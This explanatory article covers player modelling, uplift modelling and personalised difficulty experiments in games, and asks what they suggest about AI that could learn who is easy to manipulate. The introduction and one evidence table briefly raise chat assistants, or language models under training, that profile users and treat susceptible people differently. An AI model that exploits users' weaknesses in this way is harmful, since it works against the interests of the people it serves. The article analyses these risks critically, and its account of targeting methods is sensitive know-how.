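# Player modelling in games and what it shows about AI that could learn who is easy to manipulate

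## What player modelling is and what it can try to predict

Player modelling means building a computational description of a person from how they play a video game. The description can cover skill, preferences, emotions, personality traits or likely next actions. Game companies use these models to decide how hard a level should be, which opponent a player meets and which discount to show. A chat assistant can also keep a record of each user and adapt to it. If a game operator can learn from play who gives in to a sales offer, a chatbot might learn from conversation who gives in to other kinds of pressure.

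Much of the commercial interest is in free-to-play games, which are free to start and make money from in-game purchases and advertising. Few players ever pay. *Mobile Gamer Lifetime Value Prediction via Objective Decomposition and Reconstruction* (2025) reports that nearly 95% of the mobile gamers in its data spent nothing, and that more than 95% of those who did pay made fewer than five transactions. Most of the revenue in free-to-play games comes from a small share of players, whom the industry calls "whales". They may buy loot boxes, which have random contents, or virtual chips in a social casino, a slot-machine or card-game app where chips can't be cashed out. Some companies enrol their best customers in a VIP programme, with personal account managers, gifts and privileges, to prevent churn, which means a player leaving the game for good or for a set period.

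### From the log to a change in the game

Online games send their operators telemetry, which is a log of actions, times, purchases and messages. In an invented example, a player of a puzzle game fails level 40 six times in one evening, opens the shop twice and leaves without buying. An analyst or a program first condenses the log into features, which are numbers that a model can take in, such as failures per hour, shop visits and days since the last purchase. The choice of features matters a good deal. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that the same action may not indicate the same preference when it is repeated within one encounter as when it is repeated over several days.

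A model then uses the features to make an estimate, such as a 30% chance that this player will stop playing within a week. Finally, a rule or a second model changes the game based on that estimate. It might offer a discount on extra moves in the shop, or it might make the next board easier. Changing the difficulty for one player during play is called dynamic difficulty adjustment.

Companies use chains like this at scale. *Large-scale User Game Lifecycle Representation Learning* (2025) describes a numerical summary of each user's game behaviour, which software uses to choose the game advertisements and in-game items to show them. The developers ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a system to different users and compare the results. Adding the summary to an existing recommender brought in 21.67% more registered users through advertising, but increased purchases of recommended items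 by only 0.82%. These figures don't measure how much a recommendation influenced any one person.

In *Beyond Asking* (2026), a language model infers four traits from a record of play, and a generator builds levels to match. The record includes the choices a player declined as well as those the player took. When the researchers removed the declined choices, the estimates got worse for exactly those traits that a player can show only when given an opportunity. Most of the testing used synthetic players whose traits were fixed in advance. In a pilot with twelve real people, levels built from behaviour scored higher than levels built from a questionnaire, a result the researchers call directional.

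### Models from theory and models from data

*Player Modeling*, a 2013 book chapter by Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues, defines the field as the study of computational ways to model a player's cognitive, behavioural and emotional states from their interaction with a game. It distinguishes this from player profiling, which sorts people by facts that stay fixed during play, such as age, gender, culture and personality, though a profile can be used as input to a model. *Serious Games and AI* (Pérez, Castro and López, 2023) keeps the distinction and reports that personalised marketing is the industry's most common use of player models outside the game.

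Player models can be built from theory or from data. In the theory-based approach, a designer who believes people enjoy a challenge matched to their skill can, before anyone has played the game, write a rule that makes it easier after each defeat. In the data-based approach, a learning algorithm searches recorded play, often alongside players' reports of how they felt, for patterns nobody specified beforehand. Yannakakis and colleagues place most real systems somewhere between the two. In their experience, theory-based models tend to leave out features their builders never thought of, and learned models tend to pick up meaningless relationships.

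A taxonomy from the University of California, Santa Cruz, allows finer distinctions. Smith, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *An Inclusive Taxonomy of Player Modeling*, classify a model by four properties:

- its scope, which may be one player, a class of players, all players or a hypothetical player
- its purpose, which is either to generate behaviour in a player's place or to describe it
- its domain, meaning actions inside the game or human reactions outside it
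- its source, which may be automated learning from data, human interpretation of data, analysis of the game's rules, or an outside belief or theory

The combinations give 64 kinds of player model. The human reactions in the taxonomy include heart rate, reported fun, buying a game and cancelling a subscription.

One of their examples, the interactive storytelling system PaSSAGE, combines a learned model with a theoretical one. It tracks what a player does and labels someone who often fights a "fighter". It then uses a table to predict how well each possible event would suit a fighter, with a headlong assault rated high, and the game triggers the event with the best score. The label comes from the player's data, but the table relies on the designers' beliefs about what fighters like. A shop could similarly infer from play that someone is impulsive and then assume that impulsive people buy under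 a countdown timer, but that assumption would still need to be tested.

Yannakakis and colleagues doubted that researchers could learn much about individuals from player models. A player who barely touches the controls may be absorbed or bored, and statistics that hold for a population may reveal little about one member of it. Individual prediction has since improved, at least in chess. Luo and colleagues describe Maia4All, a system that adapts to one person from about 20 games. It predicts that person's moves correctly 53.2% of the time, compared with roughly 51.4% for an earlier model that accounts for skill level. The gain is small, and the system doesn't identify any named trait.

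### Four targets of prediction

A prediction about a player can have any of four targets, and accuracy on one does not carry over to the rest.

Propensity is the chance that a person does something, such as buying, whether or not anyone tries to influence them. An operator can check a propensity model just by waiting to see who buys. A trait is a lasting characteristic, such as extraversion or impulsiveness. Checking an inferred trait requires an independent measure, usually a questionnaire. Luo and colleagues note that an estimate of cautious play might predict what a player will avoid without corresponding to a stable personality trait.

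Responsiveness is how much an attempt to influence a person changes their chance of acting. Marketers call it uplift. Persuadability is a person's responsiveness to attempts to change a belief or choice, and it can vary with the topic, the method and the moment. Manipulability is narrower, covering only responsiveness to influence that works by exploiting a weakness in the person's judgement or self-control, against their own interests.

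### Measuring responsiveness

For a sales offer, responsiveness has a compact definition:

E[Y | offer, x] − E[Y | no offer, x]

Y is the outcome, for instance 1 if the player buys within a day and 0 otherwise. The variable x is what the operator knew about the player before the offer, and E is the average over players with the same x.

A player's responsiveness to an offer can differ greatly from their propensity to buy. In an invented example, player A buys 40% of the time with or without an offer, while player B buys 2% of the time without one and 12% of the time with one. A ranks first by propensity, but B ranks first by responsiveness, because the offer adds ten percentage points for B and nothing for A. If the offer is a discount, sending it to A loses money, because A would have bought just as often at full price.

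*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) sets out marketers' names for four types of customer. "Sure things" buy regardless, "lost causes" never buy, "persuadables" buy only with the offer, and "do-not-disturbs" buy unless they receive the offer. If the offer puts off none of 100 players with B's record, two are sure things, ten are persuadables and 88 are lost causes. Sales alone can't identify the ten persuadables, because no player can be observed both with and without the offer. *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling* (Gutierrez and Gérardy, 2016) treats this as the central difficulty of the method, since analysts never see the true effect on any single person and have to compare groups.

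The operator needs to hand out offers at random so that the groups are alike. Gutierrez and Gérardy call it a popular but wrong belief that ordinary sales records are always enough. Suppose A and B look the same in the log, but a sales manager can tell them apart and sends offers only to players like A. The records then show 40% of players buying with an offer and 2% buying without one. The formula gives an effect of 38 percentage points, even though the offer changed nothing for anyone who received it. Random assignment prevents this error because who gets an offer no longer depends on who was going to buy anyway.

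With randomised data, the simplest method trains one model on players who received the offer and another on players who did not, then subtracts their predictions. It can miss a weak effect, because each model is trained to predict purchases rather than the offer's effect. If half the players get the offer, an alternative is to define a variable Z that equals 1 if a player got the offer and bought, or got no offer and did not buy, and 0 otherwise. Responsiveness is then 2P(Z = 1 | x) − 1, so an ordinary classifier trained to predict Z can estimate it. For player B, Z equals 1 with probability ½ × 0.12 + ½ × 0.98 = 0.55, which gives an effect of ten percentage points. For player A, the probability is exactly one half, so the effect is zero.

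The choice of target has mattered in practice outside games. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two trials in which the City University of New York sent randomly chosen students reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. Reminding only the students least likely to file did very poorly, though an administrator with a limited budget might think of them first. Reminding students with middling chances worked best, and the preferred policy got about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone while reminding only half the students. Reminding students who were already likely to file also worked fairly well. A student's likelihood of filing can therefore be a rough guide to how much a reminder will help, but it took an experiment to find out whether to favour students with low or high chances.

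The marketing scholar Eva Ascarza studied customer retention at a membership organisation and a telecommunications firm, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*. Aiming offers at the customers most sensitive to them, instead of those most at risk of leaving, cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, offers to the customers at highest risk drove more of them away. Game companies also have an interest in predicting who will respond. *Multi-Treatment Multi-Task Uplift Modeling for Enhancing User Growth* (2024) presents a method, built for an online gaming platform, that estimates whether to give a user a treatment and which one to give.

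### What manipulability adds

Responsiveness does not measure whether the purchase was good for the buyer. Suppose that, in the player B example, somebody asks buyers a month later whether they regret the purchase. Of the ten extra purchases per hundred players, one might end in regret, or eight might. The game's log would be the same in both cases, with the same clicks, revenue and ten-point response. An analyst could tell the cases apart by running the subtraction again with Y equal to 1 only for a purchase that the player later regrets. The offer would then raise regretted purchases by one point in the first case and by eight in the second.

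Even the eight points would not prove manipulation, since people also regret purchases they made on honest terms. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, from persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person is able to weigh. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes examining the system's incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A measure of manipulability therefore needs an account of how the influence works and some evidence about the person's interests, such as regret, debt or lost sleep. Telemetry does not record those interests. A refund request is about the closest evidence it contains, and a player can regret a purchase without asking for a refund. Long play is no substitute, because retention does not directly measure enjoyment, as Luo and colleagues observe.

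### Why games suit the study of influence

Games do, though, come close to a laboratory for measuring responsiveness. Runge (2025) explains why in *Experimentation in Gaming*, a guide for developers. A live game can have a very large audience, the developer controls most of what happens in its world, and the log records play, purchases and social contact in detail. Many games have an internal economy with its own currency and goods, where a company can test prices, scarcity and promotions. Operators also repeat their attempts at influence, often weekly, as they release new events, so one player may respond to dozens of offers. Whether the player paid is a clear outcome to measure.

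Randomisation is cheap compared with most research, because the operator's software can show two players different shops. But *Affordable Uplift* (2019) notes that a random trial withholds offers from some customers the company would normally target and spends money on others it would normally skip. In a game, this extra spending is often small, since another bundle of virtual coins costs almost nothing to make.

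Experiments in games have several weaknesses. Few players pay, and a handful pay a great deal, so average revenue varies widely from sample to sample. Runge warns that loot boxes and expensive items make this worse. Novelty can inflate early results. Players also talk to each other and resent unequal prices, which limits what a company dares to test. Findings from one game may not hold outside it or in other games. Yannakakis and colleagues point out that an introverted person may play like an extrovert, and Pérez and colleagues conclude that most games used for research need their own validation.

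Runge also cautions developers against loot boxes that lure people into chasing one extremely rare item, and mentions players prone to overspend on lotteries and gambling. He says this can damage players' long-term engagement and the game's brand. That gives companies a commercial reason for restraint, but only while restraint is profitable.

Evidence on the four targets comes from sources of very different kinds.

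| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that infer traits from play | How closely behaviour in a game tracks a questionnaire score | Whether people with the trait respond more to an offer |
| Field experiments in live games | How a change in difficulty, opponents or offers alters play and spending | Whether the players end up better or worse off |
| Spending models and patents | Who will probably pay, and what a company has considered building | Whether an offer caused a purchase, or whether a patented system ever ran |
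| Court records and reporting | What particular companies did with particular customers | How common the conduct is |
| Surveys of spenders | Who reports heavy spending, regret or gambling problems | What caused the spending |
| Simulated training runs with language models | Whether training can lead a model to treat susceptible users differently | How often this happens with real users |
| Persuasion experiments with personal data | Whether knowing about a person makes an AI's message more effective | Whether the message exploits a weakness or harms the person |
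| Documents about deployed chat assistants | What data a provider holds and what it tests | What the provider does with them out of public view |

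## Studies that infer personality and other traits from play

Most researchers who try to infer personality from play give players a personality questionnaire, collect their game logs and look for statistical links between the two. The questionnaire usually covers the Big Five traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion). They judge a model by how accurately it predicts the questionnaire scores from the logs.

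These studies often report their results as correlations. A correlation (r) ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a straight-line rule based on one quantity doesn't help predict the other. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that such a rule accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4%. For models with several features, researchers report that share directly as R². They usually call a link significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time.

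### Large samples and weak links

In *Introverted Elves & Conscientious Gnomes* (2011), Nick Yee and colleagues compared the Big Five scores of 1,040 World of Warcraft players with records of their activity in the online fantasy game, such as how many kills they made and which role they played. Tekofsky's *You are who you play you are* (2017) reports that the correlations were below 0.2. *Inferring Personality of Online Gamers by Fusing Multiple-View Predictions*, by Shen, Brdiczka, Yee and colleagues, also used data from 1,040 World of Warcraft players, and added their text and social connections to the record of play. The first application it mentions is targeted advertising.

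Tekofsky's own study was about five times as large. In the summer of 2012, more than 13,000 volunteers who played the military shooter Battlefield 3 answered a 100-item questionnaire and let her retrieve their game statistics. A change to the statistics database made about 4,000 records unusable, and further exclusions left 5,426 players. She reduced their statistics to 170 measures of play style, such as kills per death and a preference for long matches, and tested each for correlation with the five traits. Because this required 850 tests, she set a much stricter threshold for significance than usual. Fifty-eight correlations met it, but none was above 0.2 and they formed no coherent pattern.

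Tekofsky concluded that play style and personality were unrelated in this game. Yee's team had found correlations about as large as hers and called the link robust. They disagree mostly about how strong a link must be to matter. Tekofsky's reading is more useful for profiling one person, because even her strongest measure left at least 96% of the variation in a trait unexplained.

She may have missed stronger links between personality and play. Her statistics were totals over a player's whole history, and she suggests that sequences of actions could reveal more, such as whether someone drives off in a vehicle at once or waits for teammates to get in. Her volunteers were also better players than average, and experts may settle on similar tactics whatever their personalities.

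The same records did show a player's age. Older players were slower and performed worse, although their speed improved faster with practice. Tekofsky also describes later work by De Vries and Spronck on 100,000 Battlefield 4 players, in which a neural network identified a player's gaming platform about 84% of the time and nationality about 44%.

Virtual reality systems record more of a player's body movement because they track the headset and hand controllers. Nair and colleagues, in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023), trained a model on 55,541 players of the rhythm game Beat Saber. Given 100 seconds of movement, it identified the right person about 94% of the time. A company could use this to link a new session to an old record, but identifying a person doesn't reveal what they are like. Kröger and colleagues argue in *Surveilling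 the Gamers* (2023) that game data can reveal personality, along with age, emotions and spending habits. They draw on patents and earlier research, so their claim about personality depends on studies like those in this section.

### Small samples and close fits

Laboratory studies with a few dozen players have reported much stronger results. *Games as Personality Profiling Tools*, an early example, recorded 275 variables for each of 44 players and found links to all five traits. In *Quantifying individual player differences*, Van Lankveld (2013) had 80 people play a story built for the study in the role-playing game Neverwinter Nights. The software kept 260 counts, mainly of the dialogue options people chose and the places they walked. A model using 17 of those counts accounted for 77% of the variation in openness. The study also found 62 significant correlations between counts and traits.

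But 260 counts and five traits make 1,300 tests, so about 65 would come out significant by chance even if play had nothing to do with personality. The openness model has 17 variables, but van Lankveld cites a rule of thumb of at least ten participants for each variable in a model, which would allow only eight here. He calculated that 260 variables would require at least 1,600 people.

He tried to fix this by deriving eleven measures from theory in the psychological literature, such as friendly dialogue choices minus unfriendly ones, and testing those instead. More agreeable people did tend to choose friendlier dialogue, with a correlation of 0.30. With only 80 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.49.

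Van Lankveld then repeated the exercise with 36 students and the opening of a commercial game, Fallout 3. This time, a model with 23 variables accounted for 100% of the variation in the 36 students' neuroticism. This is a clear case of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its sample. Of 960 correlations, 101 were significant, but he used a one-sided test and counted correlations in both directions, so chance alone would produce about 96.

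The theory-based result failed to replicate too. Agreeableness no longer correlated with friendly dialogue, and it now correlated with moving around less, which van Lankveld hadn't predicted. This doesn't rule out a real link, because he put the chance of missing a true effect with 36 players at 55%, and Fallout 3 offered many unfriendly replies and fewer chances to be nice. But a measure built for one game may fail in the next. *The Expression of Personality in Virtual Worlds* tracked 76 students for six weeks in the online world Second Life. Their behaviour was consistent over time, and conscientiousness correlated with many measures of movement, but these results, too, overlapped little with those of earlier studies.

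Small samples remain a problem even with newer methods. For *Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression*, Habibi, Pfau and Seif El-Nasr (2023) had 62 people play a modified version of Fallout: New Vegas for an hour and fill in seven questionnaires. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and tested them on players left out of the training. The best model based on actions accounted for 33% of the variation in openness, while one based on dialogue choices accounted for 46% of the variation in preference for complex explanations.

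Those figures are less impressive than they would be in a large sample, because a fifth of 62 players is only 12 or 13 people to test on. Habibi and colleagues tried to predict many scores and published the ones that worked best. As they acknowledge, some significant results were bound to turn up by chance, and they had no simpler method to compare against. Some of the links are also hard to explain, such as one between verbal aggression and picking up fewer items. An earlier attempt from the same project to use sequences of actions did worse. Chen and colleagues report guessing players' gender correctly 37.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

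Chat between players can be studied instead of their actions. Kashani, Pfau and Seif El-Nasr (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Personality on Affective States from Video Game Communication*, labelled the emotions in 3,748 lines of chat from a two-week puzzle game. They looked for combinations of up to four personality scores that would predict how often each emotion appeared. With 35 scores to choose from, there were nearly 60,000 such combinations, but only eleven players. Kashani and colleagues present the study as exploratory, and the sample is too small to support much more.

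### Simulated players

Researchers who lack participants can simulate players with a language model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Multi-modal Approaches to Complex Player Profile Classification* (Starace and Soule, 2025) used 19,413 sessions of a text-based dungeon game. Each simulated player had one of 36 profiles, which combined one of the nine moral alignments of Dungeons & Dragons, such as lawful good or chaotic evil, with one of four motivations: safety, speed, wanderlust or wealth.

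A model that used only totals, such as how often a player fought, identified the right profile 10.4% of the time, compared with 2.8% for random guessing. The researchers then tried an LSTM, a neural network that processes events in order. Their first version did no better than chance because almost all its inputs described the game's text, so it learned to recognise rooms instead of behaviour. After they reduced the text inputs and added features such as which options a player had passed over, accuracy rose to 22.8%.

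The model identified motivation correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but moral alignment only 30.3% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Starace and Soule explain the difference with the example of a player who helps a merchant. A good character might do so out of kindness and an evil one to set up a later betrayal, but the log would look the same. They recommend that games ask players about their reasons in conversation.

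These accuracy figures may not carry over to people. The researchers point out that simulated players may lack human inconsistency, learning and emotion. Real players also have no assigned profile to recover, and someone who plays a villain for an evening may be a kind person. *Beyond Asking* has the same limitation, since it also relied mostly on synthetic players. The latest work has far more sessions than the laboratory studies did, but little evidence from real people.

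### Need for cognition and self-esteem

Some traits matter more than others for influence. One is need for cognition, the extent to which a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model of persuasion, people who think hard about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while people who give it less thought rely more on cues such as an attractive or famous speaker. People high in need for cognition are more likely to think hard about a message.

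Whether people with a low need for cognition are easier to persuade depends on the message. In an invented example, a game advertises a subscription with two messages, one with a careful calculation of the savings and one with a famous streamer and poor reasons. The careful message persuades 12% of players high in need for cognition and 8% of those low in it, while the streamer message persuades 4% and 9%. A company that knew each player's need for cognition could choose the message to suit them.

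*Profiling personality traits with games* (2019), an article in an ACM journal on interactive systems, tries to infer this trait and self-esteem from ordinary game mechanics. It reports two studies in which hints, and players' ratings of themselves at the end of a level, correlated with the traits. Designers can put these mechanics into many kinds of game, whereas kills per death only makes sense in some.

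The idea about hints comes from an earlier experiment, *Inferring a player's need for cognition from hints*, with 188 participants. As the researchers had predicted, people with a higher need for cognition followed fewer hints. They chose this trait partly because it can predict which persuasion strategies work on a person, with uses such as health coaching in mind. The experiment tested one hypothesis with one simple measure, which makes it a much cleaner test than a search through hundreds of variables. But with 188 people, even a correlation of about 0.14 is statistically significant, and a link that weak would be of little use for judging any one player.

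A player may follow a hint because they dislike puzzles, but also because they are stuck, tired or in a hurry. The number of hints a player follows therefore can't, on its own, separate openness to suggestion from a need for help. A designer could separate the two by showing hints at random to equally stuck players, or by varying how good the hints are. The researchers also wanted to know whether the link would hold in other games.

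*Measuring self-esteem with games* compared how people played a specially built platform game, in which players run and jump between obstacles, with their scores on a standard questionnaire, Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale. It had two rounds, with 98 and 85 participants. Self-esteem made no difference to how well people played. The 2019 article highlights players' ratings of themselves after a level, which are a more plausible measure because people with the same game score can feel differently about it. These ratings are also close to a questionnaire item, so a link between them and the questionnaire is less surprising than one with movement or combat would be.

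### Questionnaires as the standard of truth

All the studies of real players described here rely on people's descriptions of themselves, which may be mistaken or flattering. Questionnaire scores and play also vary somewhat from day to day, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 to 1. If the true correlation were 0.5, the questionnaire's reliability 0.8 and the play measure's 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.32.

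Some of the weak results may reflect poor measurement. Longer records of play would improve the measurement, but they wouldn't help if people act differently in games. Insulting a computer-controlled character, for example, has no real victim, and a player may do it just to see what happens. Van Lankveld, writing in 2013, knew of no research comparing how people behave in a game with how they behave in the rest of their lives.

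Companies sell psychological profiles of players too. Quantic Foundry, a market research firm that Yee co-founded, offers players a five-minute survey about what they enjoy in games and says that gaming motivations express personality traits. This is the vendor's own claim, and it concerns survey answers. A person can answer a survey and a personality test consistently, so the claim doesn't show that a company can infer the trait from telemetry. Tekofsky found links between gaming motivations and personality in a survey of nearly 3,000 players, even though her much larger Battlefield study found almost no links between personality and play itself.

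### One player and a million players

A correlation of 0.3, like the one van Lankveld found for friendly dialogue, is of little use for judging an individual. Suppose a trait has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Without any play data, the best guess for a new player's score is 50, and 95% of players will fall between about 30 and 70. If the player scores one standard deviation above average on the behaviour, the best guess rises to 53 and the 95% range becomes about 34 to 72, so the player could still be well below average on the trait.

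The same correlation is more useful to an operator with a million players. Suppose the operator wants to find the 100,000 players who score highest on the trait, and picks the 100,000 with the highest play measure. A random choice would include about 10,000 of the players it wants. With a correlation of 0.3, it gets about 21,600. About 78,400 of its picks are still wrong, and it misses the same number of high scorers.

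The following figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between play and trait | Correct guesses per 100 players about whether a player is above or below average on the trait | High scorers among the 100,000 players picked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 13,300 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 17,200 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 21,600 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 32,400 |

Even the weak correlations in the Battlefield and World of Warcraft data could therefore be useful to a company if mistakes cost it little. Showing the wrong advertisement to 80,000 people, for example, may cost almost nothing. A psychologist couldn't rely on such weak correlations to make a diagnosis. Mistakes may also harm the players who get the wrong treatment, particularly if it involves pressure to spend.

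### From a trait to a response

Even a perfect trait score would not measure persuadability. To find out whether need for cognition affects the response to an offer, an operator would have to run a randomised test and compare players with high and low scores. None of the trait studies here ran such a test. Some advertising experiments have matched messages to personality, but they mostly used questionnaires or online data rather than play.

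Errors also build up from one step to the next. Suppose a play measure correlates at 0.3 with need for cognition, which correlates at 0.3 with how strongly people respond to a certain message. If the trait is the only connection between play and response, the two correlate at 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and the play measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in response.

A trait could still be useful where a company has no record of how someone responds, such as with a new player or when applying what it learned in a game to a different product. Habibi and colleagues warn that personality models could help designers exploit players' purchasing patterns or reinforce addictive tendencies. But an operator that can randomise its offers can directly measure how players respond, without knowing their personalities.

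## Experiments that adapt difficulty, opponents and story to the player

Besides varying its offers, an operator can randomly give players different boards on the same level, or different opponents, and compare how long they keep playing and what they spend. Two published trials changed the difficulty of mobile puzzle games in ways that players could not easily notice. There is less evidence on changing opponents and stories.

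### Difficulty that follows the player

Many games let players choose a difficulty, such as easy or hard, and then keep it fixed. Hunicke and Chapman's *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* describes an early alternative called Hamlet, which they built into the shooter Half-Life. Hamlet is designed to detect what they call "flailing", when a player keeps running short of the health or ammunition needed for the current fight.

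Hamlet treats the damage a player takes at each moment as random. If the damage per second has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the total after t seconds roughly follows a bell curve with mean tμ and standard deviation σ√t. The chance of a shortfall is the chance that this total exceeds the player's remaining health. In an invented example, a player with 45 points of health loses an average of 3 points a second, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of a shortfall is about 17% after ten seconds and 50% after fifteen.

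When the risk is high, Hamlet can drop a health pack nearby or make the attacking enemies less accurate. It can also weaken enemies who have not yet appeared, which players are less likely to notice. A designer chooses whether the system uses its prediction to relieve the player or to keep up the pressure. A policy called Comfort Zone keeps the player at about half health, while Discomfort Zone keeps them at 15 or 20% most of the time. Hunicke and Chapman had not finished the system and had only planned their test with heart-rate monitors, so they had no evidence about how players would react.

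### The Electronic Arts system

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier systems helped players through one bad moment at a time, without a way to determine how much help would work best in the long run. Their team at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) designed the software solely to maximise the number of rounds a person plays before leaving or finishing the game.

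The team describes a player's position by two numbers, the level and the attempt. Winning moves a player to the first attempt at the next level, and losing moves them to the next attempt at the same level. After either result, the player may instead churn, which the team defined as not playing for seven days. The team used old game logs to calculate two churn rates for each position, one for players who have just won there and one for players who have just lost.

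The expected number of rounds from attempt t at level k onwards is then:

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − c_W) R(k + 1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − c_L) R(k, t + 1)

Here w is the chance of winning, c_W is the churn rate after a win, c_L is the churn rate after a loss, and the 1 counts the current round. The software works backwards from the end of the game, where no rounds remain, and finds the w that maximizes R at each position. The team capped attempts at 30 to keep the calculation manageable.

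R changes linearly with w, so the best choice is always the easiest or the hardest board available. Suppose that players who stay after a win play 20 more rounds on average, and those who stay after a loss play 20.5 because they still have to finish this level. On the first attempt, 2% of players leave after a win and 3% after a loss. A win then leads to an average of 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 future rounds and a loss to 0.97 × 20.5, or about 19.9, so the software picks the hardest board. If 10% leave after losing a tenth attempt, a loss there leads to only about 18.5 rounds, and the software picks the easiest board. These numbers are invented, but the rule comes from the paper, and under it the software helps a player only when help leads to more rounds. Xue and colleagues chose to count rounds partly so that the software wouldn't rush people to the end of the game.

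The system changed the difficulty of a colour-matching game by choosing the random number, or seed, that sets up the board. Each level had 100 seeds. On one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest seed and 15% with the hardest, mainly because some boards start with pieces of the same colour close together. The team wanted a change that players couldn't see, because winning feels like less of an achievement if someone fails a level and then notices that its goal has become easier.

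The system's churn rates depended only on level and attempt number, so two people making their fourth attempt at level 50 got the same treatment, whatever their age, skill or spending. Xue and colleagues mention richer predictions as future work, because these would make the calculation harder.

EA tested the system on randomly chosen players, while a control group still got random boards. The ranges in the table cover separate results for iOS and Android.

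| Phase of the trial | Share of players with adjusted boards | Increase in rounds played | Increase in playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10% | 4.4–4.5% | 4.4–4.8% |
| Second month | 40% | 7.0–7.9% | 7.9–9.0% |
| Next four months | 70% | 6.3–7.2% | 7.3–8.0% |

The gains lasted for months, so they were not just a reaction to something new. They are totals for whole groups, so we can't tell whether a few players changed a lot or many changed slightly. There was no statistically significant difference in revenue from purchases. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mostly kept players who were close to leaving, and that such players rarely spend.

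### A trial with players who were losing interest

A later trial did find an effect on spending. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, analysed an experiment that a large company ran in its puzzle game, which resembles Candy Crush Saga. Players have up to five lives, lose one with each failed round and get one back every 30 minutes. After level 40, and every 20 levels after that, they reach a "gate" and must wait five days to continue.

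The company sells coins that players can use to get past these obstacles. Coins buy another life, an "extra" that makes a board easier, or immediate passage through a gate, which costs about $1. Everyone starts with 70 free coins. Before the trial, players spent money more often on harder levels and also left more often. The company expected to earn less from an easier game.

The researchers followed more than 300,000 players over 12 weeks. The trial ran from 11 June to 3 August and covered people who had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company used this simple threshold to identify players who might leave. Its software randomly assigned 41.8% of them to easier boards and kept the usual difficulty for the rest, the holdout group.

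The mildest adjustment raised the chance of matching colours landing together by 20%. Players who had played five rounds or fewer in the past week got the strongest adjustment, which raised that chance by 100% and supplied 45% more special pieces. The software rechecked each player's activity every midnight. Players who returned to 20 rounds a week went back to the usual difficulty, and those who played less got more help.

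On the first day, players with easier boards won about 51% of their rounds, compared with 37% in the holdout group. All the differences between the groups, including those shown below, were statistically significant except the difference in the probability of spending money in a given round.

| Outcome | Usual boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played on the first day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed on the first day | 0.8 | 1.5 |
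| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Chance of using an extra in a given round | 2.29% | 2.04% |
| Chance of spending money in a given round | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Rounds with a money purchase per 1,000 players on the first day | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Within a round, players had less need to buy help, so they used fewer extras and coins. But they played more rounds, and total purchases rose even on the first day. They also became more willing to pay at gates, where a stopped player's chance of spending money rose from about 0.105% to 0.124% per round. Ascarza and colleagues' explanation is that someone who has just passed several levels wants to keep going. Earlier data from the same game fit that explanation, since players who paid at a gate had passed more levels that day than players who didn't.

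After 30 days, players in the treated group had, on average, played on one more day, played ten more rounds and spent more money than those in the holdout group. The researchers estimated the added revenue at $0.07 or $0.08 per player, with 79% from purchases and 21% from advertising. They didn't have the company's actual revenue, so they assumed $4.21 per purchase and one advertisement every five rounds. At that price, the added purchase revenue equals about 14 or 15 more purchases per 1,000 players. A summary of the study by Columbia Business School, where Netzer works, gives the two percentages as increases in purchase and advertising revenue rather than shares of the added revenue.

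Some players responded much more than others. For players who had finished the first 20 levels quickly, the effects on play were about 15 to 17% stronger than average, and the effects on spending were 40 to 60% stronger. The effect on purchases was also about 55% stronger for players who were further from the next gate.

Easier boards didn't increase past spenders' play more than other players', but they raised revenue from past spenders by more than twice the average increase, and 94% of that added revenue came from purchases. Players stuck on a level, by contrast, responded by playing more, but except at gates, their spending rose no more than other players' did. These comparisons estimate responsiveness directly, because each type of player appears in both the treated group and the holdout group. The company could use them to decide whom to help, and when.

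The trial tested only people who already played little. Ascarza and colleagues suspect that keen players who enjoy a challenge might react badly to easier boards. They also can't separate the effects of mild and strong help after the first day, because by then the amount of help depended on how much each person had played.

The revenue results differ from EA's, perhaps because EA's software acted on every position in the game and could make a board harder, while this company only made boards easier, and only for people who had played little recently. The gates may also matter, since they gave players something to buy after a run of wins. One speaker at an industry talk on Candy Crush Saga compared players saved from leaving to "compound interest", because they may start spending on later levels, according to mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*.

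### A favour that players don't know about

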